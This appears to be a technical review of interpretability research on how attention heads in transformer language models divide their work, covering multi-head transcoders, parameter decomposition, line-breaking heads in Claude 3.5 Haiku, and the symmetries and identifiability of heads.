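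These results suggest that features chosen to capture the information a layer moves describe attention better than SAE features do. They are weaker evidence that each kind of information has its own condition for being moved. An SAE has to describe everything in its input, including much that the layer may never move, so it would probably do worse even if the kind of information and the condition were independent.

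At low L0, the regular single-head MTC did worse than the SAE, which shouldn't happen because the MTC could have learned the same encoder. Either training didn't find the best features, or its penalty on total activity led to features that weren't the best as measured by L0. The same problems could account for some of the factor of two to four in the main comparison. Choosing one head per feature is discrete and may be particularly hard to train.

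### How much does one feature move?

Each MTC feature writes along a single direction, so describing a head that copies any word takes many features. Luger and colleagues point out that MTCs, Lorsa and attention-output SAEs all split behaviours such as induction and succession in this way, although each behaviour might be easier to understand as a whole. The total of 100,000 features is therefore not a count of attentional features.

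Jermyn and colleagues tried to recombine features into larger units by grouping those with similar head loadings. Features with the same loadings have the same attention pattern, so they differ only in what they move. The size of a group roughly indicates how many OV dimensions the unit has. The researchers expected many small groups for behaviours like skip-trigrams, which need one dimension, and a few large ones for behaviours like induction.

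Instead, group sizes followed a smooth power law, with many small groups, steadily fewer large ones and no gap. The researchers used k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of groups, and the result held when they varied that number by many orders of magnitude. They concluded that attention behaviours may form a continuum. For example, some induction features might move large parts of the residual stream, while others move only a little.

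The groups had recognisable themes. One tracked the current token's position in its sentence or clause, another probably helped to predict delimiters, and a third handled induction in code. This is some evidence that the loadings reflect how the model works, because the training penalty didn't reward related features for using the same mixture of heads. But k-means produces groups even when the data have none, so a smooth range of sizes could also mean there are no separate units. Either way, the MTCs don't show a natural size for a replacement unit.

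### Features shared by two layers

An MTC covers only one layer, so it can't detect behaviours spread over heads in different layers. To look for them, Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on value vectors, which contain what each head reads from a token. One SAE covered all the heads in layer 4 of the 18-layer model, another covered those in layer 10, and a third covered both layers. They chose layers 4 and 10 because those had the clearest induction heads.

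To reach the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined. With the same number of active features, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers. When they grouped the joint SAE's features by head, the group sizes again followed a power law.

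A simpler explanation for the factor of two is that heads in different layers can read the same information from the residual stream. Each head computes its value vector from the stream at every token, whether or not any later token attends there. Information such as "this token is *cat*" can stay in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10, so separate SAEs for those two layers would each need a feature for it, while a joint SAE would need only one. If everything the layers read were shared in this way, L0 would fall by half.

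The result shows that the two layers read much of the same information, but not that their heads use it for the same job, because value vectors contain nothing about where the heads attend. Heads in layer 10 could also be reading what heads in layer 4 wrote, which would be ordinary composition.

The size of the advantage also depends on how the researchers combined the errors of the two separate SAEs. They divided the sum by $\sqrt{2}$. If normalised error means the share of variance left unexplained, as it usually does, averaging would be fairer for two layers with similar variance. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 2 gives a figure about 40% higher, which makes the separate SAEs look worse.

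### Following single connections

Anthropic's next method for tracing attention didn't use MTCs. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, report that MTCs and attention-output SAEs accumulated errors from layer to layer, until the unexplained remainder dominated the results. They used SAEs on the residual stream instead, and calculated how much each head contributes to the connection between two features in neighbouring layers:

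$$a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h v_s\big)\,A^h(t,s)$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions of the source and target features, and $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their activations. The features still come from a dictionary, but each head's share comes from the model's own weights and attention pattern, without the learned mixture that made the MTC result hard to interpret.

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". An early step moves information from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally", marking "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Nearly all the strong connections between these two tokens ran through the same subset of heads. Attention in those heads also came mostly from the same match, between a query feature for a first name and a key feature for a title before a name. In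 this example, that counts against the idea that the heads attend to the same token because of different features.

They then looked at the later step, in which the second "Aunt" attends back to "Sally". They picked the heads that contributed most, roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, and weakened the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where they affected those heads' attention. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

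When Kamath and colleagues held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that heads in later layers normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. This suggests redundancy between heads in different layers, whereas the MTC comparison was of heads within one layer.

In 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example of an attentional feature spread over several heads in a real language model, though they suspected that some exist. Jermyn co-wrote both this assessment and the earlier MTC work. A convincing example would be a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. Another would be a feature that appears only in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to have a different, interpretable role when strongly active.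 The heads that Claude Haiku 3.5 uses to decide where to break a line don't qualify, because each makes sense by itself.

The MTC comparison averages over a whole dictionary, so it can't provide such an example. But every MTC feature comes with a list of the heads that carry it, so researchers could pick a feature with large loadings on several heads and study those heads one at a time.

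## Which behaviours appear when weights are decomposed across heads?

An MTC learns new features to imitate an attention layer, so a feature that draws on several heads may reflect the MTC's dictionary rather than the model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the model's own weights instead of training a replacement layer. They examined three behaviours in one attention layer, head by head, and concluded that each is spread across several heads.

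The decomposed weights come from a small language model trained for this purpose. It has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads. Each head has 128 dimensions, and the residual stream has 768.

### Splitting weights into pieces

The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

A piece reads the incoming vector along $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. Unlike in the SVD, the directions don't have to be orthogonal, and a matrix can have more pieces than dimensions, so the pieces can separate rules that the model stores in superposition. Whatever the pieces don't capture goes into a remainder, which training keeps small.

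The researchers treat the query matrices of all six heads in an attention layer as one matrix with 768 rows, 128 for each head. Each query piece therefore has one read direction that all the heads share, and a write direction made of six parts, $u_c^1$ to $u_c^6$. If a piece belonged to only one head, the parts for the other five heads would be zero. Key pieces have the same structure.

The goal is to explain the model's output on any token with as few pieces as possible. A second network takes the model's activations and gives each piece a causal importance between 0 and 1 at each token. An importance of 0 means removing the piece at that token should leave the output unchanged, and 1 means the piece must be kept. Training pushes these values down and tests them by removing pieces.

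### Removing pieces in any combination

To run the test, the researchers multiply each piece by

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $g$ is its importance and $r$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays whole, while a piece with an importance of 0 can stay, shrink or disappear. The output should remain almost the same for every combination of $r$ values.

Only removing all the unneeded pieces at once would be a much weaker test, because their effects can cancel out. If one piece raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though the model uses both. The stricter test also removes each piece alone, so both count as important.

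Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which someone invents a separate set of weights for every text, designed only to reproduce the model's output on that text. These weights would pass the weaker test perfectly without describing anything inside the model. They would fail the stricter test, because keeping some of the weights for other texts would ruin the output.

There are too many combinations to try, so training picks some $r$ values at random and others with an adversary, an algorithm that adjusts them to make the output as wrong as possible. When the researchers trained without the adversary, they could later find combinations that made the model's predictions worse than random ones. They suspect that circuits pruned without such a test often omit parts that the model uses.

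An unrestricted adversary would be too strict a test. If 1,000 unused pieces each shifted a logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down, their effects would cancel out, but removing only the negative ones would shift the logit by 5. When the researchers evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same $r$ values for every text in a batch, which stops it from exploiting coincidences in a single text.

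A further penalty discourages pieces that do two jobs. If a piece is fully important on $n$ tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$. This is about 4,609 for one piece that is fully important on 512 tokens, but about 4,099 in total for two pieces that are each fully important on 256, so training favours the split. Splitting only helps if the two jobs occur on different tokens.

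The finished decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 are important at an average token. It is only an approximation, since the important pieces alone give a loss of 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The decomposition also holds up only under limited adversarial adjustment. The KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of predictions differ) is 0.83 after 20 steps of adjustment but 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces matter a great deal.

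### From pieces to attention scores

Multiplying the decomposed queries and keys gives each head's attention score as a sum over pairs of pieces:

$$\text{score}^h(t,s) = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c\cdot x_t)\,\big(u_c^h \cdot R_{t-s}\,u_{c'}^h\big)\,(v_{c'}\cdot x_s)$$

Here $c$ runs over the query pieces and $c'$ over the key pieces. The first factor measures how active the query piece is at the destination token, and the last measures how active the key piece is at the source. Only the middle factor differs between heads, and it also depends on the distance between the tokens. This model encodes distance by rotating queries and keys (rotary position embedding), and $R_{t-s}$ is the rotation for a distance of $t-s$.

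Bushnaq and colleagues focused on layer 1, the second of the four layers. This layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, so 720 query-key pairs describe where all six heads attend. The three behaviours come from four of these pairs.

| Query piece responds to | Key piece responds to | Attention goes to | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every token | Nearly every token | Recent tokens | Five of the six, some only weakly |
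| Nearly every token | Punctuation, brackets and newlines | Earlier boundaries in the text | Nearly all, at different distances |
| Linking verbs such as "is" | "it" | "it" | Mainly 1.3, also 1.5 |
| Linking verbs such as "is" | "there", "here" and "it" | Mainly "there" and "here" | Mainly 1.3, also 1.5 |

### Attention to recent tokens

Head 1.1 is the model's clearest previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Several other heads in the layer also attend to that token. The researchers traced this attention to the largest query piece and the largest key piece in the layer, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively. In head 1.1 and in other heads, the two pieces interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones.

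Removing this query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece made almost no difference. Bushnaq and colleagues also subtracted only this pair's contribution from the scores on example texts, and the attention to recent tokens disappeared. They call this strong evidence that the pair computes previous-token behaviour and that the computation is distributed across heads.

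The experiments show that the pair produces the attention. But removing a query piece removes it from all six heads at once, so attention had to fall in every head that used that piece. Attention would also fall if the heads were unrelated but happened to read the same direction.

Heads that attend by distance would probably read the same direction in the residual stream. A head can attend to the previous token, whatever it is, by using a query and a key that barely change from token to token, so that the positional rotation makes the score depend on distance. The obvious source for such a query is whatever stays constant in the residual stream, which every head in a layer reads.

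A better question is whether the heads move different information. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the heads' OV circuits overlap in what they read and write, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. They weighted directions by how much the model's activations vary along them. Without that weighting, two random heads of this size have an expected overlap of

$$\frac{d_{head}}{d_{model}+d_{head}+1} = \frac{128}{897} \approx 0.14.$$

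For the heads that attend to recent tokens, the overlap in what they read was near or slightly below the random level, and the overlap in what they write was near or slightly above it. The researchers say this weakly suggests that the heads read different information, perhaps because one head can't read enough of the stream.

Even random heads read mostly different information, so an overlap near the random level is evidence against much duplication, but it doesn't show that training divided the information between the heads. Six heads with 128 dimensions each could cover all 768 dimensions of the stream with no overlap.

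Another example suggests that attention to the previous token carries many kinds of information. In "The princess lost her crown", the model predicts "her" after "lost" with probability 0.586. One of the main paths to this prediction runs through layer 3, where attention moves information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost". Removing the piece that writes this information changes the top prediction to "his". The query and key pieces on this path are active on almost every token, so the condition for attending does not depend on gender. An attentional feature that ties one condition to one kind of information would describe this poorly, because the same condition applies whatever information the previous token contains.

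### Attention to earlier punctuation

The query piece behind attention to recent tokens also interacts with a key piece that is important on 16% of tokens. These are mostly punctuation, brackets and newlines, along with some common words such as "the" and "and". The pair directs attention to these tokens in almost every head, but the distance varies.

Head 1.4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, while heads 1.0 and 1.5 attend to those a few tokens back. Head 1.2 attends mildly, and only to very recent boundaries. In head 1.1, the pair seems to make boundary tokens attend more to themselves. Head 1.3 is harder to describe, but seems to attend to a smaller set of boundary tokens, usually nearby.

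Attention to punctuation looks more like a shared task than attention to recent tokens does, because the heads cover different distances. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that information about punctuation could help the model close a bracket or continue a list, but they didn't trace how later layers use it. The heads might instead attend to punctuation for separate reasons. For example, one head might help to close brackets while another tracks the start of a sentence. Both would need to recognise punctuation, and they could use the same key piece to do it.

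### "It is" and "there is"

The last behaviour involves a query piece that is strongly active on linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remain". Removing the piece has no effect on the output for most of these verbs. Removal changes the output mainly when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "it is unusual" or "there is a problem".

This follows from the formula, in which a query piece adds to the score only when multiplied by an active key piece. This query piece interacts strongly with just two key pieces. One responds to "it", and the other responds most to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The detector for "it is" makes mistakes because a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

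The interaction with the "it" piece is strongest in head 1.3, weak in head 1.5, and essentially absent from the other four heads. The two key pieces also tend to occur with the same four value pieces, so they move similar information. A fifth value piece occurs only with the "there" piece.

This behaviour is the most specific of the three and the least widely spread. The researchers haven't shown that head 1.5 adds anything head 1.3 lacks, so head 1.5 could simply be a weaker copy.

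### Could the method create the spread?

Every query and key piece in layer 1 has nonzero weights in more than one head. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as only weak evidence of distributed computation, and there are good reasons to expect it even without distributed computation. A query matrix turns almost any direction in the residual stream into a nonzero query for every head, unless training has reduced a head's response to that direction to zero. Since the pieces have to add up to the original weights, they must include the weights that produce these queries.

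The method also has no penalty for using more heads, but it does have one for using more pieces. Suppose two heads read the same direction $v$ for unrelated purposes. Let $u^1$ be what the first head writes and $u^2$ what the second writes, with zeros in the entries for all other heads. Then

$$u^1 v^\top + u^2 v^\top = (u^1+u^2)\,v^\top,$$

which is still a single rank-one piece. If both heads need it on the same tokens, one combined piece is cheaper than two separate ones. The penalty on frequently used pieces favours separating them only if the heads need them on different tokens.

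Attention to recent tokens is especially open to this objection because its pieces are almost always in use. In a comment on the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader asked whether the method depends on each piece affecting only a few tokens, and worried that the most important circuits are useful on many. One of the researchers replied that the pair of pieces behind previous-token attention shows the method can find behaviours that are nearly always active. The researcher also conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. Five heads with independent previous-token circuits would be such a case.

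The method still distinguishes between heads to some extent. The query piece for linking verbs has its largest weights in head 1.3, smaller ones in head 1.5 and negligible ones elsewhere. Making more pieces available also doesn't lead the method to use many more. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original.

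However, different training runs produce different pieces. On average, a piece's best match in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, another run might group the heads differently.

A more direct test would remove the query piece from one head at a time by setting only that head's part of $u_c$ to zero. If each head moves separate information, the increases in loss should roughly add up to the increase from removing the piece from all heads at once. If the heads are redundant, removing it from one should raise the loss only slightly. If their outputs are useful only in combination, removing it from one could raise the loss nearly as much as removing it from all.

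*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a later hackathon project using the same model, reports better results after the author restricted training to a single piece whose label mentioned only German. This supports the idea that individual pieces are meaningful, but it provides little evidence about whether heads share a behaviour.

### The heads that break lines

Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, is a better candidate for a behaviour that depends on several heads. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how the model predicts when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to estimate how many characters the current line contains. It then compares this count with the width of earlier lines and computes whether the next word fits.

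The character count lies along a curve in a six-dimensional part of the residual stream, and five heads in the first layer do much to build it. Each attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Head 0.1, for example, attends to the newline for about four tokens. A token has about four characters on average, so the head writes an estimate of about 16 characters. When the newline is out of range, the head writes a larger estimate. It also adjusts its estimate for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

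The other heads make this switch at different points in the line. Each head's output varies almost along a straight line, but their sum traces a curve that separates different counts. Together, the five heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

Other heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the count with the line width. A boundary head's QK circuit rotates the curve for the count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the width when the count is slightly below the width. The head therefore attends to the previous newline as the line fills up.

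Three boundary heads in the same layer produce outputs that depend on how many characters remain in the line, each with a different offset. The first head's output is similar when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain, so later layers couldn't distinguish these cases using that output alone. The second head's output varies most between 10 and 20 remaining characters, and the third's between 5 and 15. Adding the three outputs gives a curve on which all these values are well separated. The researchers could change whether the model predicted a newline by replacing its position on this curve with the position for a different number of remaining characters.

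Several heads are used here because of a limit on what one head can compute, not because of a shortage of heads. A head can only average what it reads and apply a linear map, so the curvature of its inputs limits the curvature of its output. Several heads that switch at different points can together build a more sharply curved representation.

Other models may not count in this way. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B, on tasks such as tracking bracket depth and indentation. They found the curves when the token alone determined the quantity, but not when the model had to combine information across positions. They also found that attention heads rotate these representations more strongly in some model architectures than in others.

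### Does any of this count as a confirmed example?

Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed example in May 2026, a month after Bushnaq and colleagues' paper. They also doubted that existing toy models, including Anthropic's own, represent something that happens in real heads.

None of the three layer-1 behaviours meets the standard of being hard to read in any single head but clear in several together. Attention to recent tokens is easy to see in head 1.1 alone, as is the detector for "it is" in head 1.3. Attention to punctuation comes closest to the standard because head 1.3's part in it is unclear, but nobody has shown that including the other heads makes the behaviour clearer. The same behaviours in a larger model would fail it for the same reasons, so the model's small size isn't the main obstacle.

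"Attends to the last newline when the line is nearly full" describes a boundary head well, so Luger and colleagues exclude the line-breaking heads. The description doesn't explain how the model distinguishes 5 remaining characters from 17. That requires the sum of several heads, so a researcher could miss it even after describing every head correctly.

There is a stronger case that the line-breaking heads meet He and colleagues' definition of attention superposition, because the character count is spread over several heads and the line width head does more than line breaking. Gurnee and colleagues also found that heads which normally attend from one newline to the previous one can attend to "@@", a marker used in records of code changes. This may be part of the same role, since the marker can show where to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary text, it drew attention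 away from the newline and disrupted the model's line breaking.

Heads 1.3 and 1.5 in the smaller model also take part in more than one of the behaviours that Bushnaq and colleagues describe. They avoid calling this attention head superposition. They reserve that term for a layer that spreads computations over a smaller number of heads, and note that distributed computation doesn't always involve this.

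Their results therefore don't contradict Luger and colleagues. One pair of pieces can describe attention in several heads even if each head is readable by itself. The search was also more likely to find readable behaviours, because it began with the largest and most frequently used pieces. A behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads would more likely involve small pieces the researchers haven't yet examined.

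## Does the architecture make the head a natural unit?

Interpretability researchers call a unit privileged if the architecture makes the model more likely to align its computations with that unit. Single entries of the residual stream vector aren't privileged. If someone rotated the stream and made matching changes to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would make the same predictions (leaving aside some details of layer normalisation). MLP neurons are privileged because each one passes through its own nonlinearity, so mixing two neurons before that step changes the result. A privileged unit can still lack a clear meaning, as polysemantic neurons do.

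### What separates one head from another

Like a neuron, each head has its own nonlinearity, the softmax. Suppose one head gives two tokens scores of 4 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 4. After the softmax, the first head puts 0.98 of its attention on the first token, and the second puts 0.98 on the second. If both heads used the average of the two sets of scores, each would put 0.5 on each token. No later matrix could recover the original patterns, so the model can't freely mix heads before the softmax.

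Each head also has its own bottleneck. In GPT-2 small, a head compares tokens using 64 numbers and moves 64 numbers, and two heads can't pool their dimensions to make one comparison with 128.

The layer then adds the heads' outputs. Each head is a separate term in the sum, but later layers receive only the total, which weakens the case for treating the head as a natural unit. The freedom this addition gives the model depends on which weight changes leave the total the same.

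### Re-mixing inside a head

Let $M$ be any invertible matrix with $d_{head}$ rows and columns, and replace a head's queries and keys with $q' = M^{-\top}q$ and $k' = Mk$. The scores don't change:

$$q'^\top k' = q^\top M^{-1} M k = q^\top k.$$

For example, $M$ could double the first entry of every key, which halves the first entry of every query. It could also blend all 64 entries together. Values can be changed in the same way. A second matrix $N$ turns $W_V$ into $NW_V$ and $W_O$ into $W_O N^{-1}$, which leaves the product $W_O W_V$ the same. A single entry of a head's query or value vector therefore has no special meaning. These changes don't affect the head's singular directions, because those come from the products $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, which stay the same.

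In a model shaped like GPT-2 small, these two matrices have 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² free entries across all heads, or about 1.18 million. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* reports over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters.

Rotary position embedding, which most recent models use, removes much of the freedom on the query-key side. It groups the entries of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score becomes $q^\top R_{t-s}\,k$, and re-mixing leaves it unchanged at every distance only if $M$ commutes with all the rotations. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) explains that only a rotation and a rescaling within each pair qualify. A head with 128 dimensions then has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384.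 Each pair rotates at its own speed, so the pairs are privileged, but the two directions within a pair still aren't. The rotations don't apply to values and outputs, so the freedom there is unchanged.

Many recent models also let several heads share one set of keys. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), re-mixing the shared keys then requires a matching change in the queries of every head in the group, so one head's keys and queries can no longer be re-mixed independently of the others.

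### Re-mixing between heads

Suppose two heads have the same attention pattern $A$ on every text. Their combined output is

$$\sum_s A(t,s)\,\big(W_{OV}^1 + W_{OV}^2\big)\,x_s,$$

so only the sum of their OV matrices matters. Any other pair of matrices with the same sum gives the same output, as long as neither exceeds the rank limit.

Take two heads that both attend to the previous token and can each write along only one direction. The model needs to know whether that token is feminine and whether it is plural. In the tidy version, head 1 moves the first property and head 2 the second. In the mixed version, the OV matrices are

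$$W_{OV}^1 = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV}^2 = \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The outputs below list the amount of "feminine" first and the amount of "plural" second.

| Previous token | Tidy head 1 | Tidy head 2 | Mixed head 1 | Mixed head 2 | Sum in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| princess | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, −½) | (1, 0) |
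| princes | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (½, ½) | (−½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| princesses | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |

Mixed head 1 writes the same thing for "princess" and "princes", and mixed head 2 writes nothing for "princesses". A researcher who studied either head alone would find a strange rule, even though the layer does exactly what the tidy version does.

Training might still lead to the tidy version for some other reason, but weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, isn't one. Jermyn and colleagues note that such a penalty on two factors has the same minima as a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product. Every OV matrix in both versions has a single nonzero singular value of 1, so the penalty is the same for both. Weight decay does discourage wasteful splits. If the heads had room for two directions each, head 1 could write everything at double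 strength while head 2 subtracted the excess, but the penalty would be three times as large.

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that when all heads in a layer have the same attention matrix, many different sets of values give the same function. Even the number of heads in such a layer is arbitrary. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, therefore merge heads with identical QK matrices into one before trying to recover a layer's heads from its output.

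The freedom shrinks as the patterns move apart. Suppose the model shifts some content, described by a matrix $\Delta$, from head 2 to head 1. The layer's output changes by

$$\sum_s \big(A^1(t,s) - A^2(t,s)\big)\,\Delta\,x_s.$$

If head 1 puts 0.9 of its attention on "princess" and head 2 puts 0.3 there, the tidy heads write (0.9, 0) and the mixed heads write (0.6, 0.3), which makes the model detect a plural that isn't there. So the separate softmax fixes the division between two heads only where their attention patterns differ.

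### When the patterns differ

Kim and Kim's method shows why heads with different QK matrices can't imitate each other everywhere. Take a sequence with one unusual token followed by $m$ copies of another token. At the last copy, head $h$ gives the unusual token an attention weight of

$$\frac{r_h}{m + r_h},$$

where $r_h$ depends on how much higher that token scores than the copies. With $r_h = 1$, the weight falls from 0.50 at $m=1$ to 0.09 at $m=10$. With $r_h = 4$, it falls from 0.80 to 0.29. The second weight is 1.6 times the first in the short sequence and 3.1 times the first in the long one. Rescaling one head's output therefore can't make it match or cancel the other's at every length.

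This is enough to separate the heads using only the sum of their outputs. For $H$ heads, Kim and Kim measure the sum at $2H$ values of $m$ and solve for each head's contribution. They repeat this with other tokens and match the results until they have recovered every head's QK matrix and the values it contributes to a single output number.

Several theorems establish the same point for whole layers. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that if all the QK matrices in a layer differ, the heads' outputs sum to zero on every input only if every OV matrix is zero. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger version in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. When two layers have full-rank weight matrices and no two heads within a layer share a QK product, the layers can compute the same function only if they have the same heads, apart from their order and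 re-mixing inside each head. Nearly all possible weights meet these two conditions.

These theorems support treating heads as natural units less strongly than they seem to. They show that a layer's behaviour on every possible sequence of vectors determines its heads, but training tests a layer only on the vectors that text produces. Two layers with quite different heads could give the same outputs on all of those.

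Heads that differ only slightly are also nearly interchangeable. If the second head in the example had $r_h = 1.01$ instead of 4, the ratio between the two weights would go only from 1.005 to 1.009. Kim and Kim use a two-head example to prove that distinct QK matrices alone don't limit how much a small error in the output can distort the recovered heads.

A head can also be unique without having a readable role. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* describes its theorem as showing, roughly, that each head plays a unique role, but "role" here means only that no other head can replace it on all inputs. The toy heads X and Y, which together predict a token that neither predicts alone, also meet that standard.

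### Are trained heads mostly single-purpose?

What a head could do is a separate question from what it learns to do in training. In an online exchange, a critic pointed out that researchers had derived the induction mechanism from one kind of text, and that the same heads also do other things by other means. One of the researchers behind *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* argued that most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads, and that previous-token heads are an even clearer case, especially in larger models.

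Part of the reply was that a head can appear to have a second role only because its first description was wrong. Suppose someone finds a neuron that seems to detect golden retrievers and later learns that it responds to floppy ears on several breeds. The neuron always had one role, but the first description was too narrow. By this argument, a head that matches two or three tokens instead of one is still an induction head. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small fit this argument well, since they require matches of different lengths.

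The researcher expected a gradual transition. With enough capacity, the most important attentional features would get their own heads. Less important features would share heads, and the heads shared by the least important would be too mixed to understand. Induction heads might be slightly polysemantic with one dominant job, which would be good enough for much of circuit research because the other jobs would interfere only a little. A more serious problem would be a head that mostly does something else on ordinary text, as the answer selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 does.

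The evidence for this view was informal. The researcher said it came from looking at how such heads behave on many random texts. Head 1.4 of the four-layer code model is an exception, because it relies on induction for some predictions and on matching indentation for others. One exception doesn't refute a claim about most induction heads, but nobody has counted how many there are.

Weights provide a different kind of evidence. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, asked whether the directions a head writes to overlap with the directions a later head reads from. In GPT-2 small, a head's output matrix covers a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and so does each of its query, key and value matrices. To compare two subspaces, the researchers find the smallest angle between a direction in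 one and a direction in the other, then the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to those, and so on. The projection kernel is

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i.$$

If two subspaces share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, PK is 10. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have an expected PK of 64²/768, or about 5.3. Re-mixing inside a head changes neither subspace, so it doesn't affect PK.

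Many of the highest scores in GPT-2 small are for pairs of heads that earlier experiments had linked. The output of S-Inhibition Head 8.10 overlaps strongly with the queries of Name Mover Head 9.6 and of two Backup Name Mover Heads. Previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 overlap with the keys of induction heads, as the induction mechanism requires.

Yamagiwa and colleagues then ranked all pairs of heads by PK and checked whether the top pairs contained heads with known roles. They listed 36 of the 144 heads as having known roles. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would score roughly 0.25, PK scored 0.395, while the composition score, an older measure from Elhage and colleagues, scored 0.265. PK also scored higher than the composition score in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

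These results show that a head's weights contain information about which heads it works with, but the results are modest. PK did worse than three other measures at linking outputs to values in GPT-2 small, and it missed some known links, such as those from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of S-Inhibition Heads. The researchers gave every head a single label, even though head 10.7, which they labelled a Negative Name Mover, also scores highly as an induction head.

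The comparison also assumes that heads are the right units, because the known roles came from studies that already used them as units. A stricter test would divide each layer's combined weights into 12 subspaces that don't follow the boundaries between heads, and check whether the links become weaker. If they didn't, the links would be evidence about layers rather than heads.

### Tasks with known hidden parts

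Nobody knows the true parts of a language model's computation, so a head that is hard to interpret might have many jobs, do part of a job that other heads complete, or be the wrong unit to study. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* avoids this ambiguity by training transformers on sequences from several independent hidden processes, for which the correct computation is known in advance from theory.

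The study builds on an earlier finding about the residual stream. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated sequences with five hidden processes, which they call factors. At every step each factor emitted a symbol, and the five symbols together determined one of 432 tokens. The model received only the token's number, which did not show that the token had five parts.

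To predict the next token as well as possible, a model has to track what the tokens so far reveal about the hidden state of each factor. A factor with three possible states has three probabilities that sum to one, so two numbers are enough to describe them. Two of the five factors weren't ordinary three-state processes, but they also needed two numbers each. A model that tracks the factors separately therefore needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while one that tracks every combination of states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

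The trained transformer's residual stream had 120 dimensions, but 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation. Tracking combinations of the factors would have required 135 dimensions to account for the same share. When Shai and colleagues varied one factor at a time, the dimensions used by each of the five factors added up to 14, compared with 12 for all five together, so the factors' subspaces were nearly perpendicular. A model with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

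The models still tended to represent the factors in separate subspaces when doing so reduced accuracy. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens at random, which links the factors in a way that tracking them separately can't capture. Within a few hundred training steps, the models still came to use about ten dimensions, and they expanded to more only later, when the noise was strong.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* found that a model can keep five factors in five separate subspaces without giving each factor its own attention heads. Heads can specialise in single factors, contribute to several, or combine to update one. Which of these happens depends on the number of heads, the course of training, and the spectrum of the process that generates the data.

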